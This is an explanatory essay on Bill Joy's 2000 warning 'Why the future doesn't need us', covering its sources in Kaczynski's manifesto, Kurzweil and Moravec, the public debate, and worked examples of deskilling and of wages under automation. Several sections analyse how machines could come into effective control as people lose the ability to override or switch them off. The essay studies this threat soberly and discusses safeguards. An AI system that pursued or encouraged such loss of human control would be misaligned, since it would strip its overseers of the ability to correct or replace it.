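# Bill Joy's 2000 warning: machine dependence, self-replicating technology and the debate that followed

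## Joy's essay and where its ideas came from

Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* appeared in the April 2000 issue of the American magazine Wired. Joy argued that research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) could lead to human extinction, and that people should give up the most dangerous parts of it. Such warnings were already common, but this one came from a man who had helped build much of the computing technology of his day. He took one of his main arguments from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the convicted murderer known as the Unabomber.

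Joy was 45 when the essay came out. He had studied electrical engineering at the University of Michigan and then did graduate work at the University of California, Berkeley, where he wrote much of Berkeley Unix. This version of the Unix operating system spread freely among universities and, according to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*, became the standard in education and research. In 1982 he left to co-found the computer maker Sun Microsystems, where he worked on processors and the Java programming technology and became chief scientist in 1998. By his own account, none of this had felt like work on intelligent machines. Software was fragile, and the computers he knew were so clearly unable to think that thinking machines seemed very far off.

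### How Joy came to write it

Joy dated his unease to a conversation in the autumn of 1998. He had spoken at a technology conference called Telecosm and was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness, when Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil, an inventor known for the first reading machine for the blind, held that technical progress would keep accelerating until people became robots or fused with them. Searle answered that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had dismissed such talk as science fiction before, but now he was hearing it from someone whose forecasts he respected. Even if Searle was right, his objection does little to remove the worry Joy went on to develop, since a machine can take over a job or a decision, or copy itself, without being conscious.

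Kurzweil gave Joy part of a preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted that humans would become nearly immortal by merging with their technology. Joy thought the book understated the chance of a bad outcome. He was most troubled by a passage headed "The New Luddite Challenge" (a Luddite is an opponent of new technology, after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s). The passage makes the dependence argument, which claims that people will hand decisions to machines step by step until they have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. Joy didn't learn that Kaczynski had written the passage until he turned the page.

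Joy began handing friends Kurzweil's book, letting them read the passage, and watching their reactions when they learned who had written it. He soon found similar material in *Robot*, by Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's large robotics research program. Moravec predicted that machines would eventually succeed the human species, and that in a free market they would price people out of existence.

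Joy then flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis and his wife, Pati. Hillis had co-founded Thinking Machines Corporation, which built a powerful parallel supercomputer, and Joy respected his knowledge of computing and physics more than anyone else's. When Joy raised Kurzweil's scenario of people merging with robots, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy was surprised, though he admitted he had had some warning, since Kurzweil's book quotes Hillis as willing to take a silicon body if it let him live to 200. Hillis seems to have meant the remark as reassurance, but it is less reassuring when read with the manifesto passage, because people could also drift into dependence through nothing more than small steps that they get used to.

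The last influence on Joy's essay was nanotechnology. In the 1980s he had read *Engines of Creation* by Eric Drexler, who later started the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology. Drexler's central idea was the molecular assembler, a proposed nanoscale machine that would build products, possibly including copies of itself, by placing molecules one by one. Joy raised the ethical questions at a conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to other things. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book, judged the dangers greater than Drexler had, and wrote that a breakthrough in assemblers was likely within twenty years. Hasslacher's news gave little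 direct support for that forecast, because a molecule that works as part of a circuit does not build anything. Joy's argument connecting the two was largely financial. He expected molecular electronics to make so much money that investment would flow into every kind of nanotechnology.

### Kaczynski and the manifesto

Kaczynski was a mathematician who had taught at Berkeley and later lived in a one-room cabin near Lincoln, Montana. Over 17 years he mailed or delivered homemade bombs that killed three people and injured 24, according to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008). Poynter (2015) puts the number injured at 29. The first bomb hurt a security guard at Northwestern University on May 25, 1978, according to Time's *The Unabomber* (2013). Two later bombs were meant for Berkeley, where Joy had been a student. Another gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy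 felt that he could easily have been the next target.

In 1995 Kaczynski sent out a 35,000-word essay on the ills of modern society and offered to stop the attacks if The Washington Post or The New York Times published it. The investigators wanted it published, hoping a reader would recognize the author. After much argument about giving in to a terrorist, the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, and the attorney general, Janet Reno, approved the recommendation to publish. The publishers of the two newspapers explained their decision in a joint statement on September 19. According to Poynter, only the Post printed the full text, and both papers shared the cost.

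The gamble of publishing the manifesto worked. Thousands of people wrote in to suggest suspects, including Kaczynski's brother David, who approached the FBI through a lawyer and handed over letters and papers. Analysts compared their language with the manifesto's and concluded that one man had almost certainly written both. Agents arrested Kaczynski on April 3, 1996, and found in his cabin bomb parts, 40,000 handwritten journal pages and one live bomb ready for mailing. He pleaded guilty in January 1998 and died in prison in 2023. Gelernter, whom Joy quotes in a note, wrote that he would have told the newspapers not to publish and was glad they had not asked him.

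Joy read the passage in the autumn of the year Kaczynski pleaded guilty. He called the bombings murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, and said he was no apologist for Kaczynski. But he also held that calling Kaczynski a Luddite does not dismiss his argument, and he admitted to seeing "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage." Joy adopted only its conditional reasoning about what might follow if computer scientists succeeded in making machines that do everything better than people can, and none of the program for which Kaczynski killed. Whether the reasoning holds depends on its premises, which the friends Joy showed the book to had to judge before they knew the passage was Kaczynski's.

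Joy read the passage as a case of unintended consequences and compared it to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics and mosquitoes becoming resistant to DDT. The comparison is loose, because bacteria evolve resistance under pressure from a drug, whereas the manifesto describes people who keep making choices that look sensible at the time. But both fit Joy's more general point that changes to a complex system spread in ways that are hard to predict, especially when the system involves human behavior.

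### What the essay argues

Joy calls his three technologies GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He groups them because all three allow self-replication, in which a thing makes working copies of itself that can make further copies. Anything that does this is a replicator, whether an organism, a machine or a program. One replicator can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Joy knew a mild form of the problem from computer networks, where runaway copying can at worst take down a machine or a service, and he feared the same process in the physical world.

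The essay begins with the meeting in the bar, the passage, Moravec and Hillis. Joy then contrasts GNR with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, which required rare materials or large programs. The new technologies would need neither, and he coins the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the harm they could do. He recounts some of his own life to show that he is not a Luddite. He then forecasts that by 2030 computers will be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot, and discusses robotics, genetics and nanotechnology in turn. This leads him to "gray goo," a scenario in which runaway nanoscale replicators turn living matter into copies of themselves. As a historical warning he uses the atomic bomb, which physicists kept working on after Germany's defeat had removed their original reason. He cites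 the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and he rejects both escape into space and technical shields as answers. He proposes relinquishment instead, which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. The final pages discuss how to verify such restraint, an oath for scientists, and whether people need endless growth and near immortality to be happy.

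Joy does not number his dangers, and he slides from one to another, but there are four of them:

- Dependence. People leave more and more decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back. Nobody has to intend harm, and no machine has to copy itself.
- Displacement. Machines do all the work, and people lose either their livelihood in the market or their value to the few who control the machines.
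- Runaway replication. A replicator gets loose, perhaps through a laboratory accident, and multiplies until it damages or destroys the living world. It need not be intelligent.
- Destruction by small groups. Somebody uses the same technologies on purpose, for instance to design and release a plague.

An objection that defeats one of these four arguments may not affect the others. If molecular assemblers turn out to be impossible, so is gray goo, but the dependence argument is unaffected. Joy calls self-replication the thing that should most give us pause, but the passage that first frightened him does not mention it. He proposes the same remedy, relinquishment, for all four.

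### The Year 2000 problem

The essay came out just after a widely publicized scare about dependence on computers. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, which cost around a dollar per byte in one computer of the early 1960s, so many systems might mistake 2000 for 1900. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem described "a worldwide collective crisis" in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* and warned that the United States had no national plan to keep critical infrastructure running.

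A year later the committee reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that hundreds of faults had come to light but none had caused serious disruption. Americans had spent an estimated $100 billion, about $8.5 billion of it within the federal government, and the committee judged the spending necessary. It was less sure why countries that had started late also had so little trouble. It suggested last-minute repairs, the influence of multinational companies, and operators who switched to manual control or kept extra staff on hand. A reader in the spring of 2000 could see the episode as a false alarm or as a disaster that early warning had prevented. The use of manual control bears most directly on Joy's warning about dependence on machines, because it showed that some operators could still work without them.

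### The first weeks

Newspapers covered the essay before the magazine was on sale. On March 12, 2000, Garreau, in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (2000), wrote in The Washington Post that Joy saw a risk of "something like extinction" within two generations, and stressed that Joy had invented much of the technology he was criticizing. The next day Markoff (2000) called him "an unlikely prophet." *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a short item in the Colorado press, lists NPR, CNN, Good Morning America and four other programs and networks on which he appeared that week. Wired's July letters page, *Rants & Raves* (2000), repeated a report in The Times of London that people were comparing the essay with Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. Wired was praising its own cover story, but Joy was in demand, and in October Dixon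 found him still giving at least one talk a week.

Joy's own industry received the essay more coolly. On April 5, Chaudhry (2000) wrote in *Valley to Bill Joy* that "Silicon Valley is not impressed." A more sympathetic Los Angeles Times column by Piller, *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, reported the view of the social critic Theodore Roszak, who expected the trouble to come from corporations. Roszak thought competition would defeat the cautious few and the technologies would spin out of control even without terrorists. Joy had also written about competitive pressure, but he had called the power of individuals and small groups the most dangerous part.

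Joy met several of his critics in person on April 1 at Stanford University, where Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organized a free public symposium titled "Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?" The announcement that Zero Powers (2000) forwarded to a mailing list names Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland as the main speakers. Holland had invented genetic algorithms, which improve computer programs by variation and selection. An attendee's account, Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, describes a packed hall and overflow room, and microphones that kept failing.

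Joy told the audience that he was worried because he believed the forecasts of technical progress. He asked for restraint to avoid "the democratization of evil," though the attendee could not tell what form the restraint should take. Holland did not accept the timetable. He said that software had not improved as fast as hardware, and that predictions thirty years ahead had always failed unless they had a strong theory behind them. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher on the panel, challenged Joy's call for restraint. He argued that before anyone gave up the research, people should find out whether nanotechnology favors attack or defense, which would take more research. Joy asked him whether biological weapons favor attack or defense, and Merkle said he was not sure.

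The attendee thought this embarrassing for Merkle. Several Slashdot commenters thought it a fair answer to an open question, and one of them recalled a show of hands. By that commenter's estimate, about half the audience believed that nanotechnology favors attack, about a third believed that it favors defense, and more than two thirds raised their hands when Merkle asked who wanted further study. People evidently voted more than once.

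The organism.earth transcript *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* records a different reply, in a talk evidently given by Moravec. He compared the new technologies with dynamite. Knowledge of how to make it has spread everywhere, and societies have developed defenses against its misuse, much as organisms developed immune systems. He also put the chance of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero." He took part of his reasoning from Joy, who had stressed that they need no special materials and can be developed on a small scale, but Joy had given this as his reason for stopping them. Moravec added that each small improvement gives a commercial advantage to the company that makes it.

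No one on the panel denied that intelligent machines would eventually be possible. Hofstadter conceded that this was partly because he had not invited any serious doubters.

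## How people could drift into dependence on machines

In the passage of *Industrial Society and Its Future* that troubled Joy, Kaczynski assumes that computer scientists will eventually build intelligent machines, which nobody on the Stanford panel denied. He also supposes that these machines will do everything better than people can. Paragraph 172 then describes two possible futures. Either people let the machines make all their own decisions without oversight, or some people keep control of them, and Kaczynski thought those people would be a tiny elite. The dependence argument concerns the first case, and nearly all of it is in paragraph 173.

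Kaczynski expected readers to object that nobody would be foolish enough to hand all power to machines. He agreed, and he did not expect the machines to seize power either. He thought people could end up in the same position by drifting there, in five steps:

1. Machines make decisions that bring better results than human decisions.
2. People therefore let machines make more and more of their decisions.
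3. Society and its problems grow more complex, until people can no longer intelligently make the decisions that keep the system running.
4. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.
5. People have no practical choice but to accept what the machines decide, so the machines are in effective control.

Kaczynski did not define "effective control", but for his argument to work, it must mean making decisions that others cannot in practice refuse or reverse. He refused to guess what the machines would do with that control because he thought nobody could know. His conclusion is therefore about who makes the decisions and leaves open whether the decisions would be good, so someone who expects the machines to decide well could accept all five steps of his argument without being alarmed.

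### Why people would keep delegating

Joy reprinted only paragraphs 172 to 174 of Kaczynski's manifesto, where the one reason given for delegating decisions to machines is that they get better results. That doesn't explain why people would continue once they noticed where it was leading. Kaczynski had tried to explain this much earlier in the manifesto, in paragraphs 125 to 133.

He began with two neighbors who own equal amounts of land. The stronger one demands a piece of the other's land, the weaker one refuses, and they compromise on half of that piece. The stronger neighbor later makes another demand, they compromise again, and eventually he owns everything. He stands for technology, and the weaker neighbor stands for freedom. The analogy fits poorly with paragraph 173, because the stronger neighbor deliberately takes the land, whereas nobody takes anything in the drift. But it shows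 how a person can lose everything through a series of settlements, even if each was the best available at the time.

Kaczynski used the car to show how people can come to depend on a technology without anyone wanting that result. A person on foot could once go where he pleased at his own pace, without traffic rules or technical support. The first cars didn't take this freedom away, since nobody had to buy one, and they let their owners travel faster and farther. As cars multiplied, governments had to regulate them, and drivers had to deal with licenses, tests, insurance, maintenance and monthly payments. Cities then changed until most people lived too far from their jobs and shops to walk. They had to drive or take public transport, which Kaczynski thought gave them even less control over their movement than driving. Even people who still walk have to stop at lights designed mainly for cars.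 He concluded that a technology does not necessarily stay optional just because people are free to refuse it when it arrives.

Other technologies can also become harder to refuse once some people adopt them, because their choice changes the situation of everyone else. A later passage of the manifesto gives a purer example, an educational program that parents feel bound to put their child through, even without a law compelling them, because a child without it would be an ignoramus by comparison and unemployable. Similarly, a bank's managers might start delegating decisions to machines because they like the results, and continue because every other bank now does it.

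In paragraph 128, Kaczynski explains why nobody would stop the process early. Electricity, indoor plumbing and the telephone each looked desirable when considered separately, and he thought it would have been absurd to resist the telephone. Yet he argued that all these advances together had put the average person's fate in the hands of politicians, executives and anonymous technicians whom that person has no power to influence. The logic is sound, because people who judge each advance by its own benefits and drawbacks will miss a loss of freedom that comes only from the combination. But modern technology may not have had this effect. Medieval villagers also had little control over their fate, and they could not vote against their lords.

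In paragraph 129 Kaczynski claimed that people come to depend on an innovation and can never again do without it, unless a more advanced one replaces it. He thought society as a whole became even more dependent, and asked readers to imagine what would happen if computers disappeared. In the next paragraphs he argued that resistance fails. New threats to freedom appear in so many areas that opponents cannot fight them all, and give up. Technicians, a word he used for anyone with specialized training, nearly always put their work first when it conflicts with freedom. Because opponents work only to prevent a loss, he thought most of them would relax after a victory, while scientists would keep working for their rewards. He also argued that laws and customs eventually break down, and any technology they had restrained would still be available.

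Kaczynski overstated the claim that nobody can go back. Governments have banned leaded gasoline for cars, and airlines have given up supersonic passenger flights. In both cases people had another way to do the job. The replacement need not be more advanced, since the alternative to supersonic flights was older and slower. A better version of his rule would be that people can give up a technology as long as they still have another way to do what it does. For the dependence argument to hold, people would have to lose their other ways of making decisions.

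### Where the drift could stop

Machine decisions can only be better by some measure, and someone has to choose the measure. A program that schedules shifts may give better results for the owner of a shop and worse results for the staff, who learn their hours only a day in advance. The owner decides whether to keep it. People also tend to compare average results, although they may have more to fear from a rare failure that is not apparent in the average. These doubts do little to stop the drift toward dependence. If anything, they make it more worrying, because people could delegate decisions to machines because the results are better in one respect, even though they are worse in others.

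People may keep doing something themselves even when a machine does it better, because they care about more than the result. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and people still play chess with each other. Most people would probably not let a machine choose their spouse or cast their vote, even if it chose well. Refusing to delegate is much harder for someone who earns a living from results and whose competitors have already delegated. The drift is therefore likely to be fastest in business, finance and war, and slowest where people value making the decisions themselves. Keeping those decisions offers only limited protection, because voters could still elect governments and find that none of them can change how the economy runs.

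Society is already too complex for any one person, since nobody can run a national economy alone or understand every part of a modern processor. People cope by dividing the work, so that a thousand specialists manage together what none of them could manage separately. Kaczynski's argument about complexity therefore holds only if decisions become too hard for whole organizations. Delegating decisions to machines could itself bring this about, if the machines respond to each other too quickly for any committee to meet and too often for any staff to review. But engineers can also build slower and simpler systems, and people can choose to pay for them.

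People could also come to depend on machines through deskilling, the decline of a person's or an organization's ability to do a task that a machine now does. They may lose the ability to make decisions that have not become any harder, simply because they no longer make them. Deskilling, which paragraph 173 does not mention, requires only a machine that is slightly better than people at one job, so the argument does not have to assume growing complexity or machines that do everything better than people.

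### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose an organization produces 100 units a year when its staff make the decisions and 110 when a machine makes them. Let s stand for the staff's skill at making these decisions when they don't practice. It starts at 1 and halves every five years that the machine is in use. If the managers switch the machine off, yearly output becomes

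100 × (0.4 + 0.6s)

so even staff with no skill left would produce 40. The cost of switching off is the difference between this and the machine's 110.

| Years since delegating | Skill (s) | Output after switching off | Cost of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 70 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 55 | 55 |
| 15 | 0.125 | 47.5 | 62.5 |

The machine does not improve during these fifteen years, so its lead over the staff grows only because the staff get worse. A careful manager who compared the two every year would find the machine further ahead each time, and might well take this as proof that delegating was right.

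The managers would tolerate harm from the machine up to the amount they would lose by switching it off. At the start, they would do better without the machine if its decisions caused more than 10 units of damage a year. After ten years, the damage would have to exceed 55 units a year.

Suppose the organization fails if its output drops below 60. Output after switching off is exactly 60 when s is one third, which happens after 5 × log₂(3) years, or about 7.9. From about the eighth year, the managers cannot switch the machine off without destroying the organization. Output doesn't reveal this change, because it is 110 in both the seventh and ninth years while the machine is on.

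"No way back" is a little too strong, since staff would start relearning once they made decisions again. Suppose skill returned as fast as it was lost, doubling every five years, and the organization could draw on savings to survive. If it switched the machine off after ten years, output would stay below 60 for about two years, and savings of about 5 units would cover the total shortfall. After fifteen years, output would stay below 60 for about seven years, and the organization would need savings of about 51 units, nearly half of what it produces in a year with the machine. The managers could also take back one department at a time, an option Kaczynski left out when he pictured people turning off all the machines.

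Practice helps more than savings do. If regular practice holds s at 0.7, output after switching off stays at 82 no matter how long the machine has been running. Switching off then always lowers output by 28, and the organization never reaches the point where it would fail. But practice also reduces output while the machine is in use. If the staff have to make the decisions one day in ten to keep their skill at that level, and they work at a rate of 82 on those days, average output is 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 82, or 107.2. That is still more than the 100 the organization produced before it had the machine, but 2.8 less than a competitor that never practices. The organization would see that loss in its accounts every year, but would benefit from the practice only in a year when it needed to switch the machine off, which may never happen.

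All of this depends on how quickly people forget. If skill halved every twenty years, the organization would have about 32 years before it lost the ability to go back, and somebody would probably notice. But staff also retire, and their replacements may never have made the decisions themselves. Manual control may have helped some countries through the Year 2000 problem, but it only works while people still know how to operate the equipment by hand.

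### Depending on a system and being governed by it

An organization that can't survive without a machine depends on it, but that doesn't mean the machine is in control. Kaczynski inferred control from dependence with almost no argument, which is the biggest gap in his reasoning.

People in a modern city depend on the power grid about as completely as anyone can depend on a machine, and many would die if it shut down permanently. Yet hardly anyone would say the grid governs them. It supplies current, and people decide whether to use it to light a school or a casino. Companies and officials decide what the power costs and where the lines run, and courts and voters can overrule them.

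Now suppose there is a shortage, and a program chooses which districts lose power. The residents depend on the grid as much as before, but now the system they depend on also makes decisions about them. People are still in charge if the residents can appeal, the utility can overrule the program, or the city can replace it. But suppose nobody can do any of this. No one at the utility remembers how to ration power by hand, no other program is available, and the only way to refuse a decision is to shut down the grid. The program then effectively controls who gets power, even if it isn't intelligent and doesn't want anything.

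People who depend on a system are governed by it when it makes choices about their affairs and they can't reject a choice without giving up the whole system. Paragraph 173 assumes that the machines make choices. Being unable to live without machines doesn't mean having to accept every choice they make, though Kaczynski seems to have thought it did. People might still be able to reverse a particular decision or give one machine's work to another. In the same way, a patient who can't do without medicine isn't at the mercy of one doctor if he can go to another.

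Rival systems help only if they really differ. If three companies sold lending programs to all the banks in a country, but had built those programs from the same records, a customer whom one bank turned down would probably get the same answer from the others. Rival systems also help only if people can switch between them without a ruinous interruption.

A right to contest decisions has a different weakness. If the person hearing an appeal can't judge the case without asking the machine, the appeal is a formality. Contesting decisions therefore also depends on people keeping some skill, though perhaps less than they would need to run the system, since it is often easier to recognize a bad decision than to make a good one. People could still be able to object long after they had lost the ability to run the system themselves.

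Kaczynski would have objected that practice, spare systems and appeals cost money every year and appear to do nothing in most years. The same kind of small, sensible choices that led people to delegate could also lead them to cancel the practice days, drop the second supplier and shorten the appeals. His remark that reformers relax after a victory applies here too. People can interrupt the drift into dependence at several points, but only if they keep paying for these safeguards when nothing seems to be wrong.

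### Ellul and Winner

Much of this thinking was older than the manifesto. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, studied Kaczynski's letters and copies of the journals, notes and drafts that the FBI took from his cabin. He found that Kaczynski drew his critique of technology mainly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. By the time he wrote the manifesto, Kaczynski had read Ellul's books on technology, propaganda and revolution, but none of his books on anarchism. Fleming traces the manifesto's ideas about human psychology to other writers, including the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman, but none of the five steps of the dependence argument relies on those ideas.

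Ellul published *The Technological Society* in French in 1954. Kaczynski's brother David has said that Ted considered the book his "bible," according to The Society Pages' *The Unabomber's Favorite Philosopher (and Mine)* (2012). Kaczynski told a psychiatrist that he had been delighted to find someone saying what he already thought. Ellul defined his subject, "technique," as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, at a given stage of development. The definition covers machines and also methods of management or persuasion. Ellul held that one has to look at technique as a single system, that it had absorbed human beings, and that they could no longer control it.

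Many philosophers of technology object that Ellul treats technique, an abstraction, as if it had a life and a will of its own. The Society Pages defends him by arguing that his definition of technique includes people, and that technique would collapse if they stopped taking part. The objection is stronger against paragraphs 125 to 133 of the manifesto, where Kaczynski describes technology as encroaching on freedom and forcing it to step back. It has little force against paragraph 173, where people become dependent almost entirely through their own actions, by comparing results, delegating, and failing to keep another way of doing things. The dependence argument does not require technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it, because ordinary preferences and competition would be enough to produce dependence.

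The American political theorist Langdon Winner learned a great deal from Ellul, but he described *The Technological Society* as less a systematic theory than "a wholesale catalog of assertions and illustrations," as The Society Pages reports. Winner's account of technological drift in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) does not depend on technology having intentions. People introduce each technology for a purpose, but it also has consequences that nobody intended. As innovations accumulate, so do these consequences, and society moves in a direction that no one chose.

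Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. This is a problem for the idea that people delegate because machines get better results. Suppose a school uses a program to place its pupils, and the teachers gradually start to value whatever the program can score. The program's decisions will then look better and better by a standard the teachers adopted because of it. Kaczynski wrote as if people would keep judging machines by their own standards. If Winner is right, people may lose those standards too, and they would find the loss hard to notice.

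Some people who think that technology has escaped human control are optimistic about it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called Kaczynski's manifesto one of the most astute analyses of technology he had read. According to The Society Pages, he agreed with Kaczynski in *What Technology Wants* that technology behaves like an organism with a direction of its own, but he expected it to increase human freedom.

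### Kurzweil's reply and Joy's

Joy found the passage in Kurzweil's book, where Kurzweil replied to it briefly. Kurzweil granted that industrialization had done real damage, but he thought Kaczynski's alternative was neither attractive nor feasible, because there was too little nature left to go back to and there were too many people. He believed people were stuck with technology, for better or worse.

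This is a fair answer to the demand that people give up industrial society, but not to paragraph 173. It even supports part of that paragraph's argument, since people who are stuck with a technology can't switch it off. Kaczynski himself wrote that the world's population could no longer feed itself without advanced technology. People could still be dependent if they merged with their machines, as Kurzweil forecast. There would be no separate machines to take control, but a person with a machine in his head could depend on decisions he can't refuse, such as those of the company that maintains it.

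Joy accepted the passage's reasoning but rejected the manifesto's conclusion that people would be better off getting rid of the whole industrial system. Kaczynski called the Industrial Revolution and its consequences a disaster for the human race in his first sentence, while Joy wrote that the Industrial Revolution had immeasurably improved everyone's life. Yet Joy's account of how danger builds up is close to paragraph 128. With each of the GNR technologies, he wrote, "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" leads to great power and, with it, great danger.

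This position also requires Joy to reject some of the reasoning in the rest of the manifesto. Fleming, in an earlier study quoted in UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021), summed up the manifesto's first claim as the view that modern technology is an indivisible, self-perpetuating system outside human control. If technology is indivisible, people cannot give up only the most dangerous research, as Joy asked them to. Kaczynski considered a case much like Joy's proposal, an arrangement that kept people from applying genetic engineering to human beings, and predicted that it would break down, probably soon. Joy can accept the drift and still reject this reasoning, because people could drift into dependence even if some restraints last.

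Joy's remedy seems less likely to stop the drift. The danger in paragraph 173 comes from many people making reasonable use of machines that work, rather than from any one discovery, so there is no obvious line of research that people could give up to prevent it.

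## What could happen to people whose work is no longer needed

In the second of the two futures that Kaczynski described, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines. He wrote in paragraph 174 that the average person might still control a car or a personal computer, but not the large systems. He thought an elite already controlled those in 1995. In this future, the elite would also have better techniques for controlling everyone else, and it would no longer need their work, so most people would become "a useless burden on the system."

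Their fate would then depend on the elite's character. A ruthless elite might simply kill them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would look after them, giving everyone food, a wholesome hobby and treatment for any dissatisfaction. Kaczynski objected to this outcome too. He believed people need goals that take effort to reach, and he expected the elite to engineer this need out of them or divert it into hobbies. He wrote that they might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

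Paragraph 174 makes an economic claim, that machines will make most people's work worthless, and a political claim, that these people will then live at the mercy of those who control the machines. The political claim doesn't necessarily follow from the economic one. Most societies support children and retired people, who do no paid work. But they have relatives who work, and many retired people have savings and votes, so their example doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were worth paying for. The word "burden" is also odd, because if machines did all the work, feeding everyone would cost the elite very little. The elite would gain little by killing people, but Kaczynski's more serious point is that it would also lose little by doing so.

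Joy stopped quoting there. In paragraph 175, Kaczynski supposed instead that intelligent machines are not developed and human work remains necessary. Machines would still take over the simpler tasks, leaving a growing surplus of workers "at the lower levels of ability." Those who kept their jobs would need more and more training, have to be more reliable and docile, and compete endlessly for a few positions with real power. Paragraph 176 describes a mixture of these scenarios, in which machines do the important work and people keep busy shining each other's shoes, driving each other around in taxis and waiting on each other's tables. Kaczynski found this contemptible, but his contempt is weak evidence that people would be miserable, since many like cooking for others or looking after them.

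He added that he could not imagine a plausible future more palatable than these. But he left out a fairly obvious one, in which ordinary people own a share of the machines and live on the income.

### Moravec's market and the marsupials

Moravec described how people could lose their livelihood without any elite deciding their fate or any hostility toward them. In the passage from *Robot* that Joy quotes, robot industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space. The industries can make more out of these resources than people can, so they outbid people and drive prices up until biological humans cannot afford the necessities of life.

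Moravec compared this with the fate of South America's marsupials. By his account, the continent had pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers until the Panama isthmus rose and connected it to North America. Placental mammals, which had slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, then came south and eliminated almost all the marsupials in a few thousand years.

The South American comparison illustrates that a species can lose its place to a better competitor without anyone setting out to destroy it, but it is poor evidence that this happens quickly or almost always. South America's native hoofed animals were mostly placentals, like the newcomers from the north, and some, such as the rhinoceros-sized *Toxodon*, lived alongside them for more than two million years. The large pouched predators seem to have been in decline before most northern carnivores arrived, so competition may not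 have killed them. Opossums survived, and one species now lives as far north as Canada.

The marsupial comparison also fails in a way that matters more for Moravec's conclusion, because people, unlike South America's marsupials, would own the land, mines and power plants when the robot industries started bidding for them. Higher prices would make some of these owners rich. The first people priced out would be those who own nothing and have only their work to sell. In its early stages, then, Moravec's free market would divide people much as paragraph 174 does, with owners in the place of the elite. His conclusion about humans in general also requires the owners to lose out eventually, perhaps because companies that paid nothing to human shareholders could reinvest everything and grow faster.

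Moravec thought taxation would protect people for a time, perhaps a long while. If robots made the economy twenty times as large and the population stayed the same, a 5 percent tax would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. But the money would buy less land and energy if robot industries had bid up their prices, and the government would have to remain able to collect it. Joy reports that Moravec saw people's main job in the twenty-first century as making sure the robot industries kept cooperating, through laws requiring them to be "nice."

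### Gains from trade without a living wage

Economists often answer fears of this kind with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Each specializes in the work for which it gives up the least other output. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clerk processes 40 insurance claims a day and a machine processes 4,000. At first machines are scarce, and each could earn $16,000 a day designing drugs. Using one for claims therefore costs the insurer $4 a claim, so it would pay the clerk up to $160 a day for 40 claims to free the machine for other work. Now suppose anyone can copy the machine and run the copy for $400 a day. Competition pushes the price of a machine's time down to about that level. Processing a claim by machine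 then costs about 10 cents, so no insurer would pay the clerk more than about $4 a day, which is far less than the $60 the clerk needs to live.

In general, for work that both can do equally well,

highest daily wage = daily cost of the machine × (worker's daily output ÷ machine's daily output)

The clerk still gains from trade, since $4 is more than nothing, but cannot live on it. Comparative advantage protected the clerk's income only while machines were scarce. Cheap machines would lower many prices, but if $40 of the clerk's $60 goes on rent, energy and other things that depend on land and raw materials, cheaper goods will not make $4 enough to cover them. The ceiling on pay applies only to the same work a machine does. Someone who wants a human nurse or musician may pay far more than a machine would cost, if they have an income. If most people had none, many of the remaining jobs would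 involve serving the machines' owners.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that when machines replace workers, the economy as a whole gains enough for the winners to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but markets don't make them do so. Wages can recover if investors build enough of whatever makes labor more productive, but they may not if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider whether growing numbers of machines could keep wages near subsistence, as the economist Thomas Malthus expected population growth to do.

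The formula for the wage in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows why land matters so much. In the limiting case where AI is a perfect substitute for labor,

wage = (1 − α) × K^α × (H + φa)^(−α)

Here K is ordinary capital, H is human labor, a is AI capital, φ is the amount of labor that one unit of AI capital replaces, and α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. If α is one third and AI doubles the total supply of labor, human and artificial, while K stays the same, the wage falls by about 21 percent. If K doubles too, the wage returns to its old level. Companies can build more factories, but they could not double K if it stood for land. Each further addition of AI would then lower the wage. This is close to Moravec's argument, although the formula does not imply that the wage must fall below subsistence.

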